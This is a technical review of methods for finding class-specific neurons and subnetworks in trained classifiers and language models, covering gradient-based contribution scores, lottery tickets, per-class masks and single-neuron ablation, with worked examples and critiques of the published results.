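In the intact network, u is 1, v is ReLU(−0.5) = 0, and y is 1. The output comes from b through u. Neuron v is dead, and a is active but has no effect.

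If a mask keeps only b and u, y is still 1. If it keeps only a and v, nothing suppresses v, so v = ReLU(1) = 1 and y is again 1. The two subnetworks have the same size, reproduce the output exactly and share no neurons, so a search that rewards accuracy and sparsity scores them equally, even though the network uses only one of them.

Single ablation misses b as well. Removing b turns u off, but it also turns v on, so y stays at 1 and b looks as dispensable as a. Removing b while holding v at its original value of 0 exposes b's role, because y then drops to 0.

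### Scoring neurons by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting neurons by their contribution to the output in the intact network. Their simpler score multiplies activation by gradient:

c_j = |h_j × ∂y/∂h_j|

Here h_j is the activation of neuron j, and the gradient ∂y/∂h_j is the rate at which y changes with h_j. A slight change in b changes u by the same amount and leaves v at 0, so the gradient is 1 and b scores 1. A slight change in a has no effect, so a scores 0. Neuron u scores 1, and v scores 0 because its activation is 0.

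This score was introduced as a low-compute estimate of the effect of ablation. The estimate is wrong for b, since ablating b changes nothing. Yet the score identifies the right route, because the gradient is computed on the network as it is, with v off.

The second score, *integrated gradients*, turns a whole layer up from zero to its actual activations and averages the gradient along the way:

c_j = h_j × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂h_j (αh) dα

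The list h holds all the layer's activations, and α runs from 0 to 1. Khakzar and colleagues approximate the integral with 50 steps. The scores in a layer add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with that layer's activations set to zero, which makes scores from different layers comparable. In the example, a − 1.5b equals −0.5α at every step, so v never switches on. As a result, a scores 0 and b scores 1, which add up to the output of 1.

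This works only if all the neurons in the layer are scaled together. The formula as Khakzar and colleagues print it scales only the neuron being scored. With a fixed at 1, the gradient for b would be −0.5 until b reached two thirds, and 1 after that. The contributions from these two ranges cancel, so b would score 0, as it does in single ablation.

Khakzar and colleagues justify these scores by their relation to the *Shapley value*, a neuron's average effect when added to each possible set of the other neurons in its layer. A layer of N neurons has 2^(N−1) such sets for each neuron, so computing the exact value is infeasible in a large network. In the example, adding a to an empty layer raises y from 0 to 1, and adding a when b is already there changes nothing, so a gets the average, 0.5. The same calculation gives b 0.5.

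| Neuron | Activation | Change in y after ablation | Activation × gradient | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| u | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact Shapley value divides the credit evenly because half of the comparisons for a are made without b, where v is on. It shares pruning's weakness of including what neurons would do in networks other than the intact one. The two gradient scores do better here than the quantities they are supposed to approximate.

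### What the validation tested

Khakzar and colleagues first generated images that maximise a class's score in each subnetwork. At 98% sparsity, the subnetworks chosen by contribution for a photograph of figs produced images of figs. The pruned subnetworks produced something like noise, except for distillation guided routing with gates initialised at 1. In a photograph of a bird, the neuron with the highest contribution responded to the bird's eye. These are single examples, though they fit the argument.

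In larger tests, Khakzar and colleagues mapped the important pixels by holding every neuron outside the subnetwork at its original activation and computing the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. One test removed the least important pixels first and measured the change in output as the area under a curve. On ImageNet the area was 0.010, compared with 0.041 for integrated gradients applied directly to the pixels. Another test removed the most important pixels and retrained the network on the altered images, which should lower accuracy if the map is right. On CIFAR-10 the area under the accuracy curve was 0.574, compared with 0.741 for integrated gradients on pixels. Grad-CAM, an established method that selects no subnetwork, did about equally well, with 0.009 in the first test and 0.584 in the second.

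The tests show that neurons with high contribution scores lead back to pixels that matter. Khakzar and colleagues thought it senseless to build maps from pruned subnetworks and left them out of the comparison, so the tests do not show that those subnetworks lead to worse pixels. The researchers also did not ablate the selected neurons. Because they held the other neurons at their original activations, the output for the image would have stayed the same whichever neurons they had selected.

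### What counts as absence

Both scores compare each activation with zero. Khakzar and colleagues argue that zero is a natural way to represent a missing feature in a ReLU network, more natural than a black pixel is in an image. But in a classifier, an inactive neuron can also be evidence for a class. In the two-class network with neurons for wheels, fur and a constant signal, the truck score exceeds the cat score by h₁ + 0.5h₃ − h₂. For a truck with activations (2, 0, 1), the contributions measured from zero are 2 for wheels, 0 for fur and 0.5 for the constant neuron. Measured from the cat's activations (0, 2, 1), they are 2 for wheels, 2 for fur and 0 for the constant neuron.

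The constant neuron matters when the truck's activations are compared with zero, but not when they are compared with a cat's. The reverse is true of the dead fur neuron. The comparison with zero is suitable for asking how the network arrived at its score for this truck. A claim about class experts needs the comparison with a cat, which is suitable for asking what separates trucks from cats.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the constant-neuron problem in a real network. He tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model (a network that predicts the next piece of text), on questions about capital cities with two possible answers. For each question, he chose 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The reduction also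 carried over to rephrased and new questions.

Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, and the preference barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 on a typical size of 2.53. The model needed this signal to answer, but there was no sign that it contained anything about Paris or Stockholm. A "truck neuron" found by zeroing could also be needed without containing anything about trucks, and comparing it with random neurons would not reveal this.

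### Relevance-guided pruning in language models

Contribution scores can also guide pruning itself. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, used *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts with the output and passes it backwards through the network in shares. If neuron j has relevance R_j, then neuron i in the layer below receives

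R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

where z_ij is i's activation times its weight to j, and z_j is the sum of everything j receives. A neuron that supplied 30% of j's input gets 30% of j's relevance. Adding up what i receives from all the neurons above it gives its own relevance. In the four-neuron example, the rule assigns 1 to u and b and 0 to v and a. Hatefi and colleagues average the scores over a set of reference texts and prune the parts with the lowest averages.

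The researchers compared pruning by relevance with pruning by weight size and with Wanda, which combines weight size with activation. Removing half the weights of the language model Llama-3-8B lowered its average accuracy on a range of tasks from 63.9% to 38.8% with weight size, 57.1% with Wanda and 55.2% with relevance. The researchers say weight size did badly partly because a neuron with large weights may never be active.

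The order changed when the aim was to isolate one task, *indirect object identification*, which means completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. In the 125-million-parameter OPT model, relevance found sparser subnetworks for this task than Wanda did. So the method that best preserves overall accuracy need not be the best at finding what a particular task depends on.

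Hatefi and colleagues also removed neurons from the full model, which is better evidence that the model uses them. They computed each neuron's average relevance on 128 ordinary texts and on 93 prompts that made OPT produce highly toxic replies. They then removed the 100 neurons whose relevance on the prompts most exceeded their relevance on the ordinary texts, about 0.3% of the neurons in the layers concerned. This reduced average toxicity and, in the best case, did not affect perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is when predicting ordinary text.

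The same subtraction could be useful for classes. Subtracting a neuron's average contribution over other images from its average over trucks would give a score of zero to any neuron whose contribution is constant. The toxicity result needs some caution because Hatefi and colleagues show the changes for the same 93 prompts they used to choose the neurons. Every original reply scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for toxicity, so many changes of wording would have lowered the average. The better evidence is that removing neurons chosen by Wanda or by gradients reduced toxicity less.

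Perplexity is also a weak test of whether other abilities survive pruning. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that pruning guided by the answer token made reasoning accuracy collapse while perplexity barely changed. It also found that importance could not be localised to groups smaller than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancel. Finally, it found that importance for reasoning could not be separated from importance in general. If image classifiers are similar, a ranking of single neurons may contain little information about any one class.

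Scores and mask searches can be combined. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* first uses scores to choose a promising part of the network, then prunes within it. This search was 46% faster than the baseline methods, and its result was no less faithful to the full model. The first step may reduce the dead-neuron problem because its scores come from the intact network, but pruning could still activate parts that are inactive in that network.

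### More than one subnetwork can do the job

Excluding dead neurons doesn't always leave a single candidate subnetwork. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a network with three hidden neurons, p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(x) and r = x, whose output is p − q + r. For x between 0 and 1, the output is x. Removing p or r changes it to 0, and removing q changes it to 2x, so each neuron looks essential. Yet r alone gives the right output, because p and q cancel. All three neurons are active for any positive x, and activation times gradient gives them scores of the same size, x. Single ablation missed b in the four-neuron example because of a backup, while here it makes p and q look essential when both can be removed together.

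Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the subnetworks that could do a network's task on their own. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tested every possible subnetwork and found 85 that made no errors. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they searched only the last few layers, where each hidden layer had three neurons, and found 3,209 such subnetworks.

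These counts may exaggerate the variety, since a correct subnetwork with a harmless extra connection is counted separately. The networks were also trained on very simple tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of valid explanations fell as they added operations, up to four. A classifier with a thousand classes may therefore have fewer alternative explanations, although the experiments didn't test networks at that scale.

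Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one subnetwork for indirect object identification in the language model GPT-2, then searched for another with a penalty on every connection the first had used. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections between the model's components, and both solved the task perfectly. They shared 96 connections, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%. Two random subnetworks of those sizes would share only about 46, although Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance.

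Chen and colleagues repeated the search 20 times, took the connections common to all the results, and narrowed these down to three that alone gave 86.7% accuracy. Removing any two of the three from the full model reduced accuracy to about 31%, so these connections are important. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or more, so testing connections one at a time would have suggested that none of them matters to the model's accuracy.

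Chen and colleagues instead conclude from the three connections that no part is indispensable. When they split the task by the order of the names, they found accurate subnetworks for each half that used none of the three. They argue that these alternatives are all active during normal operation, not just backups. But they tested the alternatives with every other connection set to zero, and normally silent parts can switch on under that condition. Removing pairs from the full model gives stronger evidence of what the model uses, and that evidence points to a small group.

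Differences between subnetworks can also come from the search rather than the network. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 subnetworks from five language models for a single copying task, using words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a mixed control. The subnetworks for rare and common words looked different. But connections found for only one band also helped with the others, and the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the subnetworks' performance in all but the smallest model. Repeating the search within one band also gave different subnetworks. As a control, they trained small models to use different parts for two rules, confirmed this by ablation, and found that their tests detected the difference.

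If masks for trucks and cats overlap by 0.74, that means little without a measure of how much two masks for trucks overlap. The number of sufficient circuits found also depends on how much error the search tolerates. In a model wired like a real nervous system, *ApproxBrain* (2026) found one smallest sufficient circuit at an error tolerance of 0.05, but at least three of about the same size at 0.10.

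Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Any subnetwork that lets them do this reliably is enough. Uniqueness matters more for the claim that particular neurons are experts for trucks, because a second, disjoint set would qualify equally well.

### Checks for a class-specific subnetwork

These results suggest a series of checks before anyone reads a subnetwork for trucks as an explanation of how a classifier recognises trucks.

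1. Test it on new images of every class, and count how often it accepts images that are not trucks.
2. Compare each selected neuron's activation in the subnetwork with its activation in the intact network for the same image. If many were dead or have changed greatly, the subnetwork is computing its answer in a new way.
3. Ablate the selected neurons in the full network, as a group. Accuracy on trucks should fall sharply and accuracy on other classes should hardly change. Random groups of the same size from the same layers should do much less damage.
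4. If accuracy on trucks doesn't fall, repeat the ablation while holding the originally dead neurons at zero. A fall now means that a backup had concealed the group's role.
5. Replace the activations with their averages over all classes, and then with values from images of other classes. If only zeroing does damage, the neurons probably supply a constant signal that every class needs.
6. Run the search several times for trucks, with different starting values and different photographs. The resulting masks should resemble one another more than they resemble the masks for other classes.
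7. Take the neurons that only the truck mask contains and ablate them while testing the other classes. If cats suffer as much as trucks, the difference between the masks came from the search.
8. Search again with a penalty on reusing the same neurons. If a second subnetwork with little overlap passes all the other checks, the network has at least two groups for trucks, and neither is *the* expert.

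## Tickets retrained from initial weights, for all classes and for each class

The mask searches described so far mostly keep the trained weights unchanged. A winning ticket is retrained from its initial weights, so its neurons may have different functions from the same neurons in the full network. If their functions were usually the same, a ticket would still be fair evidence about the full network.

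### Interpretable neurons in a pruned ResNet-50

In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used *network dissection*, which compares where a neuron responds strongly in test images with areas that people have labelled by colour, texture, material, part, object and scene. The method marks the places where a neuron's activation is among its highest 0.5%, then computes the Jaccard similarity between the marked area and the area of each concept. A neuron counts as interpretable if the similarity is above 0.05 for some concept.

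This threshold is low, though well above chance. If the marked area and the concept's area are the same size, a similarity of 0.05 means they share just under 10% of their pixels.

Frankle and Bau used iterative magnitude pruning with rewinding. Accuracy matched the full network's until 16.8% of the weights remained, and was about a percentage point lower at 10%. They dissected the last group of layers, which has 2,048 neurons, in three networks with different random starts. The number of interpretable neurons and the number of different concepts held steady until 16.8% of the weights remained, then gradually fell. Objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler concepts such as colours.

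Pruning made the network neither more nor less interpretable until accuracy began to suffer. Before the experiment, they had considered that pruning might make a network easier to interpret by removing connections that obscure a simpler function, which would have helped anyone who reads tickets as explanations.

They also checked whether individual neurons still responded to the same concepts. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable neurons were still interpretable, and about 70% of those responded to the same concept as before. So roughly 56% of the originally interpretable neurons kept their concept through repeated retraining. Comparing neurons by position makes sense because the ticket restarts from the full network's early weights.

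It is hard to know whether 56% is high or low, because Frankle and Bau don't report the same figure for the full network retrained from the same early weights with the training images in a different order. Some neurons would change their concepts even without pruning, so only the difference between the two figures would be due to the mask.

The experiment also can't show which neurons the network relies on. Frankle and Bau removed individual connections, so the pruned networks had as many neurons as the original. Dissection measures what a neuron responds to, and Morcos and colleagues had shown that this is a poor guide to whether the network relies on that neuron.

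### Concepts and heat maps under pruning

A network could keep the same number of interpretable neurons but base its decisions on different ones. In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) examined the decisions of two networks as they pruned 10% of the weights per round. One was a ResNet-50 that identifies 200 bird species, and the other classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant.

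For each pruned network, they trained a small two-stage model on its internal activations. In the bird version, the first stage predicts which of 108 traits the bird has, such as a grey breast or a hooked bill. The second stage predicts the species from these traits, with one weight for each trait-species pair. The three traits with the highest weights for a species serve as its explanation.

The lists changed a great deal as the network was pruned. In the main table, which covers ten species, 19 of the 30 traits listed for the full network were still listed when 90% of the weights remained. This fell to 12 at 73% of the weights and 6 at 23%. Random lists would share less than one trait with the original 30. For the house sparrow, the full network's list was a grey breast, black upperparts and brown as the main colour. At 23% of the weights, it was a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped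 bill. For malignant lesions, the list for the most heavily pruned network included a typical pigment network, which Ghosh and Batmanghelich consider clinically irrelevant to malignancy.

They conclude that pruned networks rely on different concepts, and suggest this as a reason for the loss of accuracy. The lists are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear. More than a third of the traits had already changed after the first 10% of the weights was removed, and the paper gives no measure of how much the lists would change if the small model were fitted twice to the same network. Many replacements were similar to the original traits, such as a grey throat for a grey breast. With 73% of the weights remaining, the list for the white pelican was a yellow belly, yellow underparts and yellow as the main colour, so some of the changes are probably noise.

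The small model also uses information that the pruned network fails to use. With about 28% of the weights left, the network identified 48% of the birds correctly and the small model identified 66%. The lists therefore have the same problem as refitted last layers. They show what one can decode from the activations, even though the network was clearly not using those activations well by this stage.

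The pruned bird networks were also not winning tickets, because they were less accurate than the full network, which reached 84.8%. The lists therefore can't show whether a ticket that matches the full network's accuracy also makes its predictions for the same reasons.

Ghosh and Batmanghelich also made heat maps with Grad-CAM, which weights each channel's activation map by the channel's effect on the class score and adds the maps together. For a rusty blackbird, the full network's heat map highlighted the bird's body, while the map from the network with about 23% of its weights remaining also highlighted the background. They compared the maps by eye for a handful of species.

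*Can You Win Everything with a Lottery Ticket?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports more positive results for tickets. It compares many pruning methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet, and finds that a ticket at a suitable sparsity, between 20% and 99.08%, can match or beat the full network on interpretability and three other properties.

Their result depends on how they measure interpretability. A review of the paper, also called *Can You Win Everything with A Lottery Ticket?*, describes two of the measures. *Fidelity* is the error left after fitting a linear function to the network's outputs on slightly altered copies of an image. *Stability* is how much the fitted function changes from one copy to the next. Lower is better for both, and magnitude-pruned tickets did clearly worse on these measures than networks pruned at random or before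 training.

But a network that gave the same output for every image would get a perfect score on both measures. Randomly pruned networks may have done well because they had learned less. Both measures describe how smoothly the output changes with the image, not which neurons produce it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also dissected tickets trained on ImageNet and found some neurons they could describe with combinations of concepts, which is consistent with what Frankle and Bau saw.

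### One ticket per class

Each of these tickets uses one mask for all classes. In *Routing the Lottery*, Stefański, Presta and Byra (2026) instead found a ticket for each class and trained the tickets together, so that the tickets share weights wherever their masks overlap. In the first of two stages, they ran iterative magnitude pruning on the data for one class at a time, always starting from the same random weights θ₀, which gave each class k its own mask m_k.

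The second stage trains all the subnetworks jointly. A batch of data for class k goes through the network with mask m_k applied, and the update changes only the weights that m_k keeps:

θ ← θ − η (∇L ⊙ m_k)

Here η is the learning rate and ∇L lists how fast the loss L changes with each weight. Suppose the network has three weights, the truck mask is (1, 1, 0) and the cat mask is (1, 0, 1). Truck batches then change weights 1 and 2, and cat batches change weights 1 and 3. Weight 1 therefore has to work for both classes, while weight 2 is trained only on truck batches.

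According to the appendix, each subnetwork in the image-classification experiments is a yes/no classifier trained on balanced batches, so its training data also include images of other classes. This avoids the one-class trap, which could affect a truck subnetwork trained only on trucks. The description of the algorithm suggests such single-class training, since in it each subnetwork trains only on its own subset.

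Stefański and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 using a shortened version of the compact convolutional network GhostNet, with about 126,000 prunable weights. They compared it with one mask shared by all classes and with ten separate networks, each with a mask for one class. The table gives the results at 25% sparsity. *Recall* is the share of a class's images that the subnetwork accepts, and *precision* is the share of accepted images that belong to the class. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and the share of other images that the subnetwork rejects. The last column is calculated from balanced accuracy and recall.

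| Method | Weights in total | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision | Other images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing the Lottery | 103,000 | 0.781 | 0.821 | 0.282 | 26% |
| One shared mask | 94,000 | 0.711 | 0.480 | 0.479 | 6% |
| Ten separate networks | 944,000 | 0.712 | 0.701 | 0.233 | 28% |

The ranking by balanced accuracy was the same at 50% sparsity, except that the two baselines nearly tied. At 75%, the class tickets scored 0.772, the separate networks 0.760 and the shared mask 0.732.

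### What the low precision means

A recall of 0.821 and a balanced accuracy of 0.781 imply that each subnetwork rejects 74.1% of the images of other classes (2 × 0.781 − 0.821 = 0.741) and accepts the remaining 25.9%. With 1,000 test images in each of the ten classes, the truck subnetwork would accept about 820 images of trucks and about 2,330 other images, so nearly three quarters of the images it accepts would not be of trucks.

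On average, about 3.2 of the ten subnetworks accept each image (0.821 + 9 × 0.259). For example, the cat, dog and frog subnetworks might all accept a photograph of a cat. Stefański and colleagues describe this as a preference for recall over precision, and suggest that stricter thresholds or combining subnetworks could recover some precision. They don't report how often the ten subnetworks together pick the right class.

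This is a serious gap because the method uses the context to choose which subnetwork to run ("routing"), and in this experiment the context is the class label, which a classifier is supposed to predict. One could run all ten subnetworks on an image and take the most confident answer, but the results don't show how accurate that would be. The problem doesn't arise in the experiment on removing noise from speech, where the masks correspond to indoor, outdoor and transport recordings, because a device could know where it is before it processes the sound.

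The comparison with the shared mask is also uneven. The shared-mask network was almost certainly an ordinary ten-class classifier, which assigns each image to one class, while the class tickets classify each image as positive for about three. A ten-class classifier with 48.0% accuracy wrongly assigns, on average, 5.8% of the images from other classes to a given class. This gives a balanced accuracy of 0.711, which matches the table.

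A fairer comparison would use the shared-mask network's three highest-scoring classes instead of only the highest. The network would match the class tickets' balanced accuracy if the right class were among those three for 81% of images. That seems achievable, since its highest-scoring class is right for 48% of images, but Stefański and colleagues don't report how often the right class is in the top three. The class tickets' advantage over the shared mask may therefore come entirely from giving each subnetwork a yes/no task, not from the separate masks.

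The ten separate networks are a better comparison because they answer the same yes/no questions, but they also have one mask per class. Unlike those networks, the class tickets share weights, so a weight kept by several masks learns from the data for several classes. The class tickets' higher score is therefore evidence that sharing weights helps, but it provides little evidence about whether specialisation helps.

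The best evidence for specialised masks comes from a different task. Stefański and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce a single photograph by predicting the colour at each position. One version had a separate mask for each region, such as sky or trees. The other had one mask for the whole photograph but received the region as an extra input, so both versions had information about the region.

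Over ten photographs at 25% sparsity, the separate masks scored 18.86 decibels on a standard measure of image quality and the single mask scored 15.94, which means the separate masks had about half the squared error. The separate masks used more weights in total, 48,000 compared with 40,500, but this can't explain the gap, because at 50% sparsity they used only 36,500 and still scored 17.25. So a network can do better when different parts of the data have their own connections, at least in this task. This result is about how to train networks, and it doesn't show how a network trained without masks divides its work.

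### Overlap between the class masks

If the masks reflect what the network needs to recognise each class, similar classes should have similar masks. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the average Jaccard similarity between the masks for two classes was about 0.86 in shallow layers and 0.31 in deep ones. Stefański and colleagues conclude that the early layers contain general filters for edges and textures, and that later layers are specialised. Hu and colleagues drew the same conclusion from their masks on trained networks.

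As with those masks, the average overlap depends on how much of each layer survives pruning. Random masks that kept 92% of a shallow layer and 47% of a deep one would have the same similarities, 0.86 and 0.31. Stefański and colleagues don't report the share kept in each layer for these comparisons, so the drop could mean only that pruning removed more of the deep layers.

Differences between class pairs within the same layer are more informative. In deep layers, the masks for cats, dogs, horses and deer overlapped by 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for unrelated classes. In shallow layers, the overlap was 0.89 for cats and dogs and 0.88 for deer and horses, slightly above the average. Vehicles grouped less strongly.

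The researchers also compared mask similarity with closeness of meaning in WordNet, a database of English words. The rank correlation was between 0.6 and 0.7 for cats and deer, and between 0.2 and 0.3 for aeroplanes and trucks. Each correlation covers only the nine other classes, and with nine points it has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The animal results suggest a relationship, but the vehicle results are compatible with there being none.

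This comparison also lacks a second mask for the same class. If two truck masks overlapped by only 0.35 in deep layers, for example, the masks for related animals would be about as similar as two masks for the same class.

The weight counts raise another doubt about how specialised the tickets are. At 75% sparsity, each mask keeps about 31,000 weights, and the ten tickets together use 38,000. If the 38,000 includes every weight kept by at least one mask, any two masks share at least 24,000 weights, which is a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.63. Random masks of this size would have a similarity of about 0.14. The ten tickets would then be mostly one shared network with a few additions for each class. That much overlap is hard to reconcile with the low similarity that Stefański and colleagues report at sparsities up to 70 or 80%, unless the parameter count leaves something out.

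### Subnetwork collapse

Beyond 70 to 80% sparsity, the masks for different CIFAR-10 classes suddenly became more alike, and balanced accuracy dropped sharply. Stefański and colleagues call this *subnetwork collapse*. They attribute it to heavy pruning, which forces the subnetworks to use the same few weights, so they lose their specialisation and therefore their accuracy. They saw the same pattern at slightly higher sparsities on CIFAR-100, where each of eight masks served a group of related classes. They propose using the overlap between masks as a warning that pruning has gone too far, because computing it requires no labelled images.

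The rise in overlap is a real finding, since random masks overlap less as they get sparser. So the last weights to survive pruning must be much the same for every class. One possible reason is that all the masks start from the same θ₀. A weight that happens to start large may stay among the largest whichever class the network trains on. The surviving weights would then depend more on the random initialization than on the class.

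It is less clear that the overlap causes the loss of accuracy. Any network loses accuracy when too few weights remain, even one with a single mask and so no overlap. Each pruning step also removed a larger share of the remaining weights, because the number removed was fixed at 4,096. That was 3% of the weights at the start but a third of them when only 10% remained.

The image-reconstruction experiment doesn't fit the explanation well either. As quality dropped, mask similarity fell towards zero in one analysis of the ten photographs but rose in a closer look at two photographs. Among the fifteen regions of one photograph at 50% sparsity, regions with more overlap had better quality, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Stefański and colleagues suggest that well-reconstructed regions rely on more shared weights. If so, overlap between masks isn't harmful in itself, and a rise in overlap is an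 unreliable warning outside the setting where they found it.

### Separating shared weights from specialist ones

Overlapping masks suggest a way to divide a network. The weights that every mask keeps might form a general core, and those that only one mask keeps might be specialists. Nasif, Jahin and Mridha (2025), in *Disentangled Lottery Tickets*, propose this as a hypothesis. They build on COLT (Cyclic Overlapping Lottery Tickets), a method by Hossain and colleagues for finding tickets in fewer rounds. As Nasif and colleagues describe it, COLT works as follows:

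1. Divide the classes into groups, and train one copy of the network on each group from the same initial weights.
2. Prune each copy by weight size.
3. Keep only the weights that survive in every copy, reset them, and repeat.

COLT discards any weight that only one copy found important. Nasif and colleagues suspect that these weights are the interesting ones. They would let each copy go through all its pruning rounds independently, since imposing the common mask after every round keeps the copies alike. For two groups of classes with masks m₁ and m₂, they define three kinds of ticket:

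- the *core*, m₁ ∩ m₂, which both masks keep
- the *specialists*, m₁ \ m₂ and m₂ \ m₁, which only one mask keeps
- the *union*, m₁ ∪ m₂, which at least one mask keeps

They predict that the core transfers best to new tasks, that each specialist works for its own group of classes, and that the union is more accurate than the core.

The paper gives no accuracies, overlaps or other results with which to judge these predictions. Nasif and colleagues state in the online abstract that experiments on ImageNet and Stanford Cars (photographs of 196 car models) confirm all three, but the text presents the experiments as a plan and has a section on anticipated results.

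The planned tests would also not settle whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose each mask keeps 10% of the weights and the two masks share half of these. The core then has 5% of the weights and the union 15%. The union could easily be more accurate because it is three times as large, even if the extra weights were chosen at random. A proper control would add random weights to the core until it was as large as the union.

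In the most direct test, Nasif and colleagues plan to split the car models into two halves, find a specialist for each half, reset it to its initial weights and train it on *all* the models. They expect each specialist to do well on its own half and perform near chance on the other. This is unlikely, because a specialist trained on every car model would probably learn something about all of them, regardless of which models its weights had suited before. Even the ResNet-20 that Frankle and colleagues trained with a random mask reached 85.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A better test would apply the specialist's mask to a network already trained on all the models and leave the weights unchanged.

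Masks also differ for reasons other than specialisation. Nasif and colleagues cite Movva and Frankle (2021), who trained sibling networks on the same task and found that the intersection and the union of their masks performed about as well as the original tickets. If two masks for the same classes differ, some of the difference between masks for different classes must be due to chance. A control for this is to divide the images at random, so that both halves contain every class, and count the "specialist" weights that still appear.

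*Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* describes an earlier consensus method that makes tickets only from weights that survived pruning across different tasks. These tickets trained about as well as ordinary ones, which is also evidence against the idea that the discarded weights are essential. However, a small loss confined to a few classes might not show in overall accuracy.

### From trained specialists to an ordinary network

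Stefański and colleagues show that one network can hold several partly separate subnetworks, each trained to detect one class. But the training method guarantees some of this specialisation. If only the truck mask keeps a weight, that weight is updated only on truck batches and is switched off in the other subnetworks, so deleting it afterwards cannot affect the subnetwork for cats. This would be true even if the ten masks were drawn at random. A useful first control would be to repeat the joint training with random class masks of the same size and overlap. If the random masks did as well, the pruning stage would not have identified anything specific to the classes.

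An ordinary classifier trains without such protection. Every weight is available for every image, and errors on all ten classes change the same weights. Training with SGD might still produce some weights that are used only for trucks, but nothing in the method requires this.

The class tickets could help to find out. One could train an ordinary network on all ten classes from the same θ₀, then delete the weights that only the truck mask keeps. If this made the network much worse at recognising trucks but not cats, while deleting random weights from the same layers did little harm, then the truck ticket would include weights that the ordinary network uses to recognise trucks.

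Even a positive result would identify connections, which might not point to any particular neuron. To find a neuron specialized for trucks, researchers would have to use class masks that remove whole neurons, or switch off neurons directly in the trained network and measure the effect on each class.

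## Removing neurons and measuring the damage class by class

In 2018, two groups switched off neurons one at a time in ordinary trained classifiers and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. One group found almost no relationship between a neuron's selectivity and how much the network relies on it. The other found that removing one selective neuron can ruin a network's performance on a particular class.

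### Overall accuracy and single classes

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a neuron's class selectivity index predicts the damage from removing it. They used a fully connected network for MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and measured the change in each network's loss on test images of all classes together. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was close to zero, at 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The researchers suggested that highly selective neurons may harm a network, and that studying them to understand the network may be misleading.

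Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured the damage separately for each class. (This is a different Zhou from the one behind the supermask experiments.) Their main example is an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a channel that responds to beds from its last convolutional layer lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, and also hurt accuracy on fountains and hot springs. Removing a single channel from any of the last three convolutional layers never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. In the last of these layers, though, more than half the channels lowered accuracy on at least one class by over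 10 points when removed.

Both results can hold because overall accuracy is an average over classes. Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, and removing one neuron lowers accuracy by 45 points on trucks and by 1 point on every other class. Overall accuracy falls by (45 + 9 × 1)/10 = 5.4 points. With 1,000 equally common classes and damage only to trucks, it falls by 45/1,000 = 0.045 points. If removing a different neuron lowered accuracy on every class by just 0.1 points, overall accuracy would fall more than twice as much. Ranking neurons by overall damage therefore favours neurons that help every class a little over neurons that are essential to one class.

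This arithmetic explains the ImageNet result better than the other two. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes, so if removing a neuron lowered accuracy on one class by 45 points, overall accuracy would drop noticeably, by at least 4.5 points, unless other classes improved. Morcos and colleagues nevertheless found many highly selective neurons in the MNIST network whose removal had minimal effect. Either the network did not use these neurons much, or other neurons could replace them.

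The bed channel isn't a class expert by the earlier definition, because youth hostels and bedrooms both depend on it. It seems to detect an object that the network uses to recognise several kinds of room. The waterfall channel is closer to being a class expert, but the network also relies on it for more than one class.

### How well selectivity predicts the damage

Zhou and colleagues compared each channel's selectivity with the largest loss of accuracy that removing it caused in any class. They describe the relationship as particularly strong. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, give the correlation as about −0.22 and call it significant but relatively weak. The correlation is negative because a loss counts as a negative change, so removing more selective channels tended to cause a larger loss in the worst-hit class.

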